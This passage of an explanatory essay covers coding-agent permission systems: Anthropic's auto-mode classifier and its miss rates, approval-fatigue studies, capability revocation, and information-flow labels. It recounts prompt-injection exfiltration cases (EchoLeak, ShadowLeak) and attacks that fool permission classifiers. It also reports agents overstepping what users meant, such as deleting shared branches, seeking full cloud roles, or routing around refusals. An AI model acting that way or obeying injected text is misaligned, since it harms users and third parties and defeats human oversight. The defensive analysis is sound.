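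Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. By mid-September, Microsoft had not released a fix, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Anthropic and OpenAI had rejected the reports about folders but fixed this flaw, presumably because pinning is meant to guarantee exact content. Running different code under the same pin breaks the vendors' own guarantee, whether or not one accepts their threat model.

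### Asking again, and how often

Critics of folder trust propose nearly the same remedy. When the user trusts a project, the harness would hash every file that can start a program or change the agent's permissions. It would recompute the hashes at each start and, if any differed, show the user what changed and wait for approval. Mindgard's version would also show who made the change and would cover the scripts that these files refer to. Cursor adopted a check of this kind in 2025, after Check Point Research found that Cursor's approvals, too, depended only on a server's name. Mindgard reports that the fix took thirteen days. It also reports that Codex already computes a suitable fingerprint but doesn't use it to withdraw trust.

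Mindgard expects very few extra prompts, because server configurations stay the same for months. This is plausible for the configuration files, though Mindgard gives no measurements. But the program that a configuration starts can change even if the configuration doesn't. Red Hat (2026) describes a chain in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script and the script reaches an MCP server, although the user approved only the installation.

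Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports a case found by James Lagermann of the security company Corelight. A server set to one fixed release had run with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 had changed version, including the cryptography library. The launcher did not use the project's list of exact package versions and fetched current ones whenever it rebuilt the installation. A harness that hashed every package and prompted the user after each change would have produced at least 14 prompts for this one server. The hash that Mindgard proposes would have missed all of the changes and produced no prompts.

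Corelight avoided both outcomes by freezing five servers. It installed each one once from a list of exact package hashes, started it directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the list. Whoever maintains the list must then keep it current. In one frozen server, 40 packages were older than those the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night.

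Signed releases require less effort from the user because the harness stores the publisher's key and accepts any update signed with it, including urgent repairs, without prompting for approval. This protects against someone who takes over a repository but not the key, though not against AIR's other attacker, who publishes a harmless plugin and makes it malicious after people have installed it.

Breen admits that some users will approve a prompt about changed files without reading it. But such a prompt is easier to answer than most if it appears rarely and shows a specific change, such as a new command replacing an old one.

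### Rights that outlast their task

The opposite mismatch occurs when the approved object stays the same but the reason for approving it no longer applies. MCP's incremental scopes have this problem, since an agent given write access to fix a typo keeps that access afterwards. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats how long a right lasts as something to enforce, and describes Portico, a program that enforces it for coding agents.

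Suppose the task is to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it through to a second. Portico starts from a written contract for the task. At first, the agent can use the first file and its tests. The contract lists the second file as available on request, and forbids the project's packaging notes throughout. When the agent requests the second file, Portico issues handles, which are capabilities for reading and writing that file during one episode of work. Once the tests pass, Portico withdraws the handles and rejects any attempt to reuse them. Each call has to satisfy

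*allowed* = *global* ∧ *phase* ∧ (*initial* ∨ *live*)

Here *global* means that no general prohibition applies, and *phase* means that the right fits the current stage of the task. The right must also belong to the initial set or come from a grant that is still in effect. The set of usable rights can therefore shrink, unlike the set of MCP scopes.

Portico ends or restarts a grant only in response to the result of a test that Portico itself started, an event from the surrounding workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person. If the model writes that it has finished a step, Portico logs the sentence as untrusted text. Otherwise, injected text could cause the model to keep a grant open.

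Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Until Portico withdrew the grants, the two systems made identical decisions and completed the tasks equally well. Afterwards, Portico rejected all 10 attempts to reuse an old right, while the other version allowed all 10. In a separate test, Portico blocked all 6 forbidden writes, while the version without withdrawal allowed all 6.

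The difference after closure follows almost directly from the design, since one system withdraws rights and the other does not. Withdrawing rights did not reduce the number of completed tasks, which is more informative, though the tasks were small and someone had written a contract for each. In the broader comparisons, the same contracts also defined what counted as a violation, so those results don't show whether the contracts matched what a user would want. The scores for reuse after closure, however, were based on a separate file that Portico never read.

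Another comparison gave the agent a longer list of actions under the same enforcement. No forbidden action ran in either case, but blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84. Removing actions from the list when their permission expires may therefore save the agent some wasted attempts, though the comparison covered only four episodes.

Portico cannot make the model forget a file it has read, so revocation protects against later writes and transfers better than against disclosure. Every call also has to pass through it. Portico denies shell commands that it can't classify unless someone approves them, which may bring back many of the prompts that a contract was meant to avoid. Handling several calls at once can also reopen the check-to-use gap inside the monitor. A grant may close after Portico approves a write but before the write happens, so the system has to check the handle again immediately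 before the write takes effect.

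## What a user's approval authorises

Most of the controls described so far leave hard cases to a person. A harness prompts the user before rerunning a blocked command outside the sandbox, and Portico requires approval for shell commands it can't classify. If the user clicks "yes", the action goes ahead. These designs assume that the user's consent is informed.

Consent here means permission for an action and its foreseeable effects. The harness records a click as an input, but a click doesn't always mean the user has consented. A user who approves a build command, for example, hasn't consented to a theft that the prompt gave no sign of. Users can also consent without clicking, since typing "delete the branch called test-2" authorises the deletion before any prompt appears.

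The case is harder when a user could have foreseen an action's effect from the prompt but approved the action without reading the prompt. An employer might reasonably hold that user responsible, but the approval provided no protection because the user would have approved anything.

Approving one thing can also approve another. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent investigates a task and proposes a plan before it edits the source. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, one of the ways to accept the plan also switches the session to auto mode, in which a model, rather than the user, reviews later actions. A user who has read the plan closely may not have thought about who will check the agent's work. The key combination that normally changes the permission mode also approves the plan if the approval question is open, so a user could accept a plan by accident.

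### How much a vague request covers

In a case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user told an agent to "clean up my branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a project. The user had local copies, and the team's server held the shared ones. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them.

A user who asks an agent to delete old branches hasn't specified how old a branch must be or whether to include branches on the server. Deleting a local copy of a branch that also exists on the server does little harm, but deleting the server's copy could destroy the work of a colleague who never agreed to it, even if the user's account has permission to delete it. The request therefore supports listing the candidates and perhaps removing local copies that exist elsewhere, but it is poor evidence of consent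 to any other deletions.

A user who told an agent to "cancel my job" specified the action but not which job. The agent found no exact match on the computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. In another case, Anthropic staff asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent sought a role with full control of the cloud account. That request was unambiguous because it specified both the action and its limit.

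Auto mode interprets requests narrowly. Anything the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. Anthropic adds in its configuration guide that a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, but that "force-push this branch" does. Narrow interpretation makes delegation less useful, because people delegate work partly to avoid specifying it. A user who has to name every branch to be deleted may save little effort by using an agent.

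### What high approval rates show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The company infers that many people click through prompts by reflex. Approval fatigue is the usual term for this tendency to examine requests less closely as they accumulate.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive. If nearly all prompts concern harmless commands, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's own classifier let through more than 99% of ordinary tool calls in a test, and that isn't evidence that it failed to check them. The comparison with plans is also loose, because users may reject a plan when they want a different design, and the option to reject it invites them to tell the agent what to change. A permission prompt for a test command gives them much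 less to disagree about.

The number of people who avoid the prompts altogether is better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop prompting them about shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules covered any Python or Node script, which in effect allows almost anything. Zhong and colleagues attribute these choices to the number of prompts users would otherwise face, which can reach hundreds in a session.

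Users who approve fewer actions individually may still be supervising the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's usage data as suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which it describes as a change in the form of oversight. A user can interrupt an agent that is drifting off course over several minutes, but is unlikely to react in time to stop a single command that deletes a database.

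### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how people respond when asked to approve a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

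The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People became less careful as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

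With this many trials, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, but the test may not reflect everyday practice. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Some may have assumed, correctly, that a test environment couldn't be harmed. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, which would make the result look better than it would be in normal work.

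Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether the same people fail repeatedly or whether most people would catch the next one. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If it used only a few, the 1,053 trials provide less information about the classifier than the same number of trials with more varied commands would. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who worked fastest and read least, unless the vendor chose at random when to make the swap.

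Finally, the comparison counts only missed dangers. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the real classifier's score means little without a separate measure of how much harmless work it blocks. Anthropic also had the same interest in the outcome as in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. Still, the gap is 75 percentage points, and none of these objections seems large enough to reverse it for a person clicking through prompts. They matter more for an engineer changing a production system who knows what is at stake.

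The table also suggests that a tired person adds little as a second check. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, but they caught 6. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### How the permission classifier decides

A permission classifier is a model that decides in the user's place whether a proposed action may run. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, most actions never reach it. Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search, edits to files inside the project, and commands that match a narrow rule the user wrote. The classifier checks the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

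The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the same material before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to evade the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user.

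The configuration guide sets out an order of rules, which amounts to

*allowed* = ¬*hard* ∧ (¬*soft* ∨ *exception* ∨ *intent*)

A *hard* block is an unconditional prohibition, such as the one on sending private data outside. A listed exception can lift a *soft* block, such as the one on force-pushing. The user's *intent* can also lift a soft block, but only if their message directly and specifically describes the action. The user's consent isn't enough to lift a hard block, so to upload the data anyway, they have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

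The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It withholds the results because an attacker's text would enter through them. If text on a web page causes the agent to upload a password file, the classifier receives only the call to upload the file, which the user never requested.

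In Anthropic's tests, also giving the classifier the explanations and results made it do worse on cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages are therefore its evidence of consent, and without them it can judge only how dangerous an action looks.

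This design also hides relevant facts from the classifier. The classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a query from one it invented. It also doesn't receive the result when the agent checks whether a repository is public, so the user may have to state it. Anthropic has since supplied some facts separately, including whether a push goes to a public destination and whether a command would discard uncommitted work.

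*Ajar* (2026), an outside test of auto mode, placed instructions in the system prompt so that the agent would propose particular calls. When the same instructions were in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. A system that respects its user should largely behave this way, but as a result, anything the classifier treats as the user's message can act as consent.

When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the work looks authorised even if the user never requested it. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the agent delegates, while it can still detect that the agent made the choice. The classifier also reads a project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, but ignores auto-mode settings stored in the project because a downloaded repository could contain settings that grant exceptions.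 The guide's example of a standing instruction is a ban on force-pushing, which only tightens the rules. An instruction that appeared to give permission would be more troubling, because a contributor, rather than the user, may have written it.

Models also differ in how well they take account of authorisation. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guard models on pairs of cases that share an operation but differ in what was authorised. Authorisation determined the right verdict in 24 pairs, and three models judged both cases correctly in 4, 23 and 20 of them respectively. A guard that recognises dangerous commands may therefore still be unreliable at identifying who authorised them.

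### Error rates and a worked example

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for the classifier on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out. The fast filter alone would have let through only 6.6% of the 52 real overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls.

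Suppose that 10,000 actions reach a reviewer and 10 of them are dangerous. This proportion is only an assumption, but it allows a comparison:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| A person refusing 5% of dangerous commands | 9.5 | Not measured |
| A person refusing 13.6% | 8.6 | Not measured |
| Fast filter alone | 0.7 | About 850 |
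| Full classifier | 1.7 | About 40 |

The full classifier blocks about 48 actions in this example, and 40 of them are harmless. Five out of six blocks are therefore mistakes, even though the classifier wrongly blocks only one in 250 harmless actions. This is tolerable if a mistaken block usually leads to only one retry. But users could also learn to override blocks without much thought, and approval fatigue would then return in another form.

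Of the ten dangerous actions, 1.7 still run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%, so a user who leaves an agent running for weeks can expect an occasional failure. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change) as permission to overwrite shared history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The hardest part of the classifier's task is therefore deciding what a vague request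 authorises, which a person would also have to decide.

Later results are better, though they come from different tests. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the revised version caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Independent work is less favorable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a stress test of auto mode with deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which some escalations went unnoticed.

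Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures fit the testers' results but can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

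### Rules that users write in advance

If people judge badly in the middle of a task, they might do better by setting limits beforehand. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking an airport ride. The day's goals required 11 of these actions, while the other 7 went beyond the goals, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions.

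One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions and passed the other 10 to the participant. Members of the third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

Participants with their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 53.9% for those helped by the model and 59.6% for those asked to approve every action. After statistical adjustment, the gap between rules and approving every action was 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32. The smaller gap between rules and model review was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

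Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, 133 had a participant's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Private information is the clearest example. No task required any, so a "never" rule would not have interfered with the work, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't know in advance that no task would need it, which is the basic difficulty with setting a general rule.

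Yan's measure counts every action outside the task as a failure, which is questionable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Someone who reads a plain description of an extra action and likes the idea has consented to it, even if the original request didn't cover it. But this doesn't explain all the approvals. In 56 cases, participants were asked to approve an action that they had said before the session the assistant should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

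The study is also limited as evidence about auto mode. The model in Yan's second group could flag an action for the participant to review but could not block it. It flagged all 7 unrequested actions, along with 3 required ones, and the participants then let nearly half of the 7 through. If the model had blocked every action it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have stopped 3 of the 11 actions the user wanted.

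Developers also write rules, often as sentences in an instruction file, but according to Anthropic these don't change what Claude Code permits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules from these files with the product's enforceable controls. An automatic count found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, but human reviewers confirmed only about a third of the matches they checked, which would put the true figure at roughly 6%. Permission patterns can match only a command, a path or a web domain, so they can't enforce a rule about a file's content, such as "never commit secrets". A classifier can read such a rule, but it applies the rule by judgement and will sometimes make mistakes.

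### Prompts that show the consequences

Another remedy leaves the decision with the user but improves the content of the approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts with a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the file name is ordinary. The user can recognise the violation only by knowing how the agent made the file.

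The Cumulative Consent Ledger interface shows the user's original restriction, word for word, and the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, it shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the recorded steps that support this. It doesn't label the action a violation. The information comes from a monitor that records the agent's operations without relying on the agent's account of them. If the details of an approved action change before it runs, the system checks again, which guards against the use of outdated approvals.

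In a study published in November 2026, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. Twenty people used each of four interfaces:

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
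| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The full log and the consequence statement contained the same facts, so comparing them shows how much it helps to connect those facts for the reader. The statement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points after adjustment, but this effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts at all. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with each interface.

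The rates look much better than the 13.6% from Anthropic's study, but the conditions explain a good deal of that:

| Study and kind of prompt | Bad requests shown to each person | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompt | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, plain description of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

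People who meet a bad request every few minutes have reason to keep looking, but in real work they may see one in thousands of requests. The table doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because the participants and the kinds of harm also differed, but it gives reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of human review. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk when violations are rare.

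Detailed prompts also take time. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes and cancel much of the benefit of having an agent, so they are practical only if they appear rarely. The reader must also trust the monitor's summary, and a confident but wrong summary could mislead people more than a bare command. The study didn't test wrong summaries. When the monitor ran without a human and blocked whatever it flagged or couldn't determine, it cut unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

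### What practitioners say about their decisions

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so these answers are compatible with the testers' much poorer performance.

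Developers' stated limits may not match what they allow. 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, while 98.1% were more willing to grant permission for read-only access. But read access usually includes credential files, and the word "read" in a permission prompt doesn't identify what the files contain, so a developer who sincerely holds both views can still let the agent read a password.

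Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" on twenty similar requests may be tired or late for a deadline. A tool that learned from those clicks would treat approvals given out of fatigue or haste as standing permission. They also report cases where an agent stayed within its permissions but did more than the user intended. One participant gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change a single project, and the agent changed others too.

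A refusal can be as unclear as an approval. After one participant denied several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the participant couldn't tell whether the new route complied with the refusals. A user who says "no" might want the agent to leave one file alone, or to abandon any approach that needs the password in that file. Current prompts rarely let the user say which, so the agent has to guess the scope of a refusal, as it does with a request.

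Other proposals try to keep reviewers attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests deliberate friction in the interface, software that flags careless approvals, and a rule that people shouldn't approve actions they benefit from. The last is a common safeguard in accounting, but a developer working alone with an agent has nobody else to approve its actions.

### Whether a classifier should hold the decision

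The case for auto mode depends on comparing it with what it replaces. A quarter of sessions already ran without prompts, and the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so even a classifier with a miss rate of 11% or 17% prevents a great deal of harm. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews each action, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

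Critics argue that automatic approval should be compared with sandboxing. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that attackers could mislead automatic approval. Willison and Johann Rehberger, who had also defeated auto mode, both say that an agent exposed to attackers is safe only inside a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials. In a few of Rehberger's runs, the classifier allowed a malicious program to start and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. The classifier made the outcome worse in those runs, which can happen whenever a safety check is able to block repairs as well as attacks.

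A sandbox can keep an agent away from credentials, but if the task requires access to the server that holds the shared branches, the sandbox cannot determine whether the user wanted them deleted. Permission prompts are not a good fallback either. AI Now considers human oversight insufficient, partly because of prompt fatigue.

Another objection, separate from error rates, is that for many people no principal appointed the reviewer in the way an employer appoints a manager to approve expenses. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, interactive terminal and editor sessions now start in auto mode on every plan unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise, and the user sees a notice the first time. In these cases, the vendor selected the reviewer, wrote its built-in rules and later replaced the underlying model with a newer one.

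This objection can be overstated. The same vendor wrote the harness that previously prompted users for approval, and users relied on that too. They can turn auto mode off or require a prompt for chosen commands, and if the classifier returns no verdict, the action doesn't run. The classifier also gives the agent no new rights, because the agent already has the user's. It can only block an action or let it through. But when it mistakes "clean up the PR" for permission to overwrite shared history, nobody has agreed to that action, and someone reading the log of approved actions could conclude that somebody had.

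It therefore seems sounder to treat the classifier's verdict as a prediction about consent. A prediction is good enough for actions that someone can undo, because errors are easy to repair. For the few actions that are irreversible or affect other people, the system could show the user the consequences and require them to name the specific action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this division with a model of a reviewer who gets tired. In its opening example, a guard that refers five actions a day to a person produces a better outcome than one that refers five hundred. This result comes from a simulation, not a study of people, and it doesn't show how to choose the five. A classifier could refer the cases where its confidence is low, but this would leave out most of the misses that Anthropic examined if the classifier had high confidence that the user had agreed.

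## Tracking untrusted content and limiting what it can cause

People answering permission prompts, and classifiers that replace them, mostly judge one action at a time, but an attack can consist entirely of actions that look ordinary. An office assistant has to read its user's files, read email from strangers, and deliver its results. If one agent can do all three, a stranger's email can lead it to send the files to that stranger. The assumption of separable rights, that permissions that are safe individually are also safe together, therefore fails for a very common set of tools.

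### Two rules about combinations

Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposed a broader version, under which an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
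| Input | "exposure to untrusted content" | "process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Access | "access to your private data" | "access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| Effect | "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal your data" | "change state or communicate externally" |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | Supervise the agent, or start a new session |

The trifecta describes only data theft, so it doesn't cover an agent that reads outside email and can delete customer records but can't send anything. Under the Rule of Two, the same agent has all three properties, so its actions need human approval or another reliable check.

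Willison's advice is for people who combine tools themselves. A vendor can fix a leak in its own product, but nobody can fix one that arises between two suppliers' tools. A single tool can also create a leak. GitHub's MCP server could read both strangers' public issues and private repositories, and use pull requests to expose what it had read.

Meta illustrates its rule with an email assistant. The developer can let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each option blocks the theft but removes something a user might want.

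In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of "change state", but he soon objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and changing state as safe. He thinks this pair can do harm even without private data or sensitive systems. The disagreement depends on how broadly one reads "sensitive systems". If the term covers anything worth protecting from change, the rule misses few harmful cases, but then nearly every useful coding agent has all three properties.

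Meta also lets an agent switch configuration within a session. For example, it can search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. But the web text is still in its context, so an injected instruction could lead the agent to damage those systems instead of stealing data. The switch is safe only if the agent also loses the ability to change the internal systems.

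### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's internal data to an outsider. Copilot answers an employee's questions using the mail and files that the employee can read. As *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes, the attack only required the employee to ask a question for which Copilot retrieved the attacker's email. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

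| Stage | What the system relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider emails an employee | Any delivered message is material for Copilot | The outsider's text is available to the model |
| The employee asks a question | Outside mail and internal files can share a context | The text can influence how the model uses the files |
| Copilot answers | An answer is only something to display | The answer contains an image address with private data in it |
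| The interface loads the image | A Microsoft service on the approved list is a safe destination | The service passes the data to the outsider |

Microsoft had protected several of these stages with a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved domains, but the attack got past all of them. A review of Copilot's permissions might also have missed the problem, because Copilot had no tool for sending email and the data left through the way the interface displayed an answer. The trifecta is therefore harder to avoid than it sounds, since even a user who can list every connected tool can't list every side effect of showing a page.

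Aim's researchers told TechRepublic, in *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

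Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production AI system is doubtful. Willison lists similar flaws in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and other products from 2023 onwards, and described EchoLeak at the time as an extended variant of them. A better-supported claim is that EchoLeak was new in not requiring the victim to click a link.

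A related attack called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have found no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no known victims.

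### Labels, the low-water mark and non-interference

The Rule of Two restricts an agent based on what it could do during a session. A system can be more permissive if it tracks what the agent actually reads and restricts the agent only after it has read untrusted content. Information-flow control, a field of computer security that dates from the 1970s, does this by attaching labels to data. An integrity label records whether the system may rely on the data when deciding what to do, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

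*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual rules for combining labels. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Anything derived from two documents is readable only by people who may read both. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read the other, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

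Kenneth Biba defined the corresponding rule for running programs in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the research organisation MITRE. Under his low-water-mark policy, every program *s* and every file *o* has an integrity level *i*. When the program reads the file, its own level becomes

*i*′(*s*) = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*))

and it may afterwards change only files whose level is no higher than its own. The program's level is therefore that of the least trustworthy thing it has read so far, and it never rises again.

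The rule that David C of the NCSC recommends, that a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose information it processes, has the same form. The model with its context takes the place of the program, and the party's text takes the place of the file. Rights are sets, not levels on a single scale, so the minimum becomes an intersection. If the model has rights *R* and reads text from a party with rights *R*ₚ, it keeps

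*R*′ = *R* ∩ *R*ₚ

This intersection covers everyone whose text the agent read, so it includes the stranger from the Sentry attack, whom an intersection over everyone who delegated authority would leave out.

Biba's policy was meant to prevent corruption, so it limits only what a program may change. A program that has read a stranger's message may still send a company secret to the stranger's mailbox, because the mailbox has a low integrity level. The NCSC's version covers all privileges, so the model would also lose the right to open more company files. But any files it had already read would remain in its context, and it could still email them to the stranger, because the stranger is allowed to email himself. Preventing theft therefore also requires confidentiality labels.

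Non-interference is a stricter standard for judging such systems. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982): one group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can observe. For secrets, the first group is the people who handle them and the second is the public. For integrity, the first group is the strangers and the second is whoever relies on the trusted results. Suppose *d* and *d*′ are two states of the world that differ only in untrusted data. Then the requirement is

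*trusted*(*d*) = *trusted*(*d*′)

where *trusted* is the part of the system's output that carries a trusted label. A stranger may rewrite an email in any way and the trusted output stays the same.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for agents written in a small programming language with labels. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so an attacker can't defeat it by changing the wording. But it protects only values that still count as trusted, and an ordinary tool-calling agent soon has none. Every result the agent reads joins the same context, and everything the model writes next is derived from that context. According to the paper, such an agent can't meaningfully use an email function that checks labels, because the check would always fail.

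Shi and colleagues use a related idea to organise research on agent security in their survey of 104 papers, selected from 279 records. They argue that most threats arise from a mismatch between how much a system trusts a belief and what it lets the agent do because of that belief. An attacker's text corrupts the agent's belief, the belief produces an intention, and the permission system allows the intended action because it never checks what the intention was based on. They want systems to enforce the rule that "low-trust beliefs must not drive high-risk permissions".

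In their scheme, a belief has high trust only if the evidence for it is strong enough and someone has verified its source. The source check is close to an integrity label, which ordinary software can record and pass along. The evidence requirement is harder to enforce, because something has to estimate the evidence's strength. If a model does this, the permission again depends on a judgement that an attacker can try to influence.

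### A mail agent with labels

Kolluri and colleagues describe two policies that they consider sufficient for most tool calls. *Trusted action* allows a call if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. *Permitted flow* allows a call that sends data if every recipient is allowed to read that data. A call that changes something important must satisfy trusted action, while a call that sends data out can satisfy either policy.

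Suppose a user asks an agent to settle a delivery date with a supplier. The agent reads the contract, which the user's own company wrote, and then the supplier's latest message. The labels change as follows:

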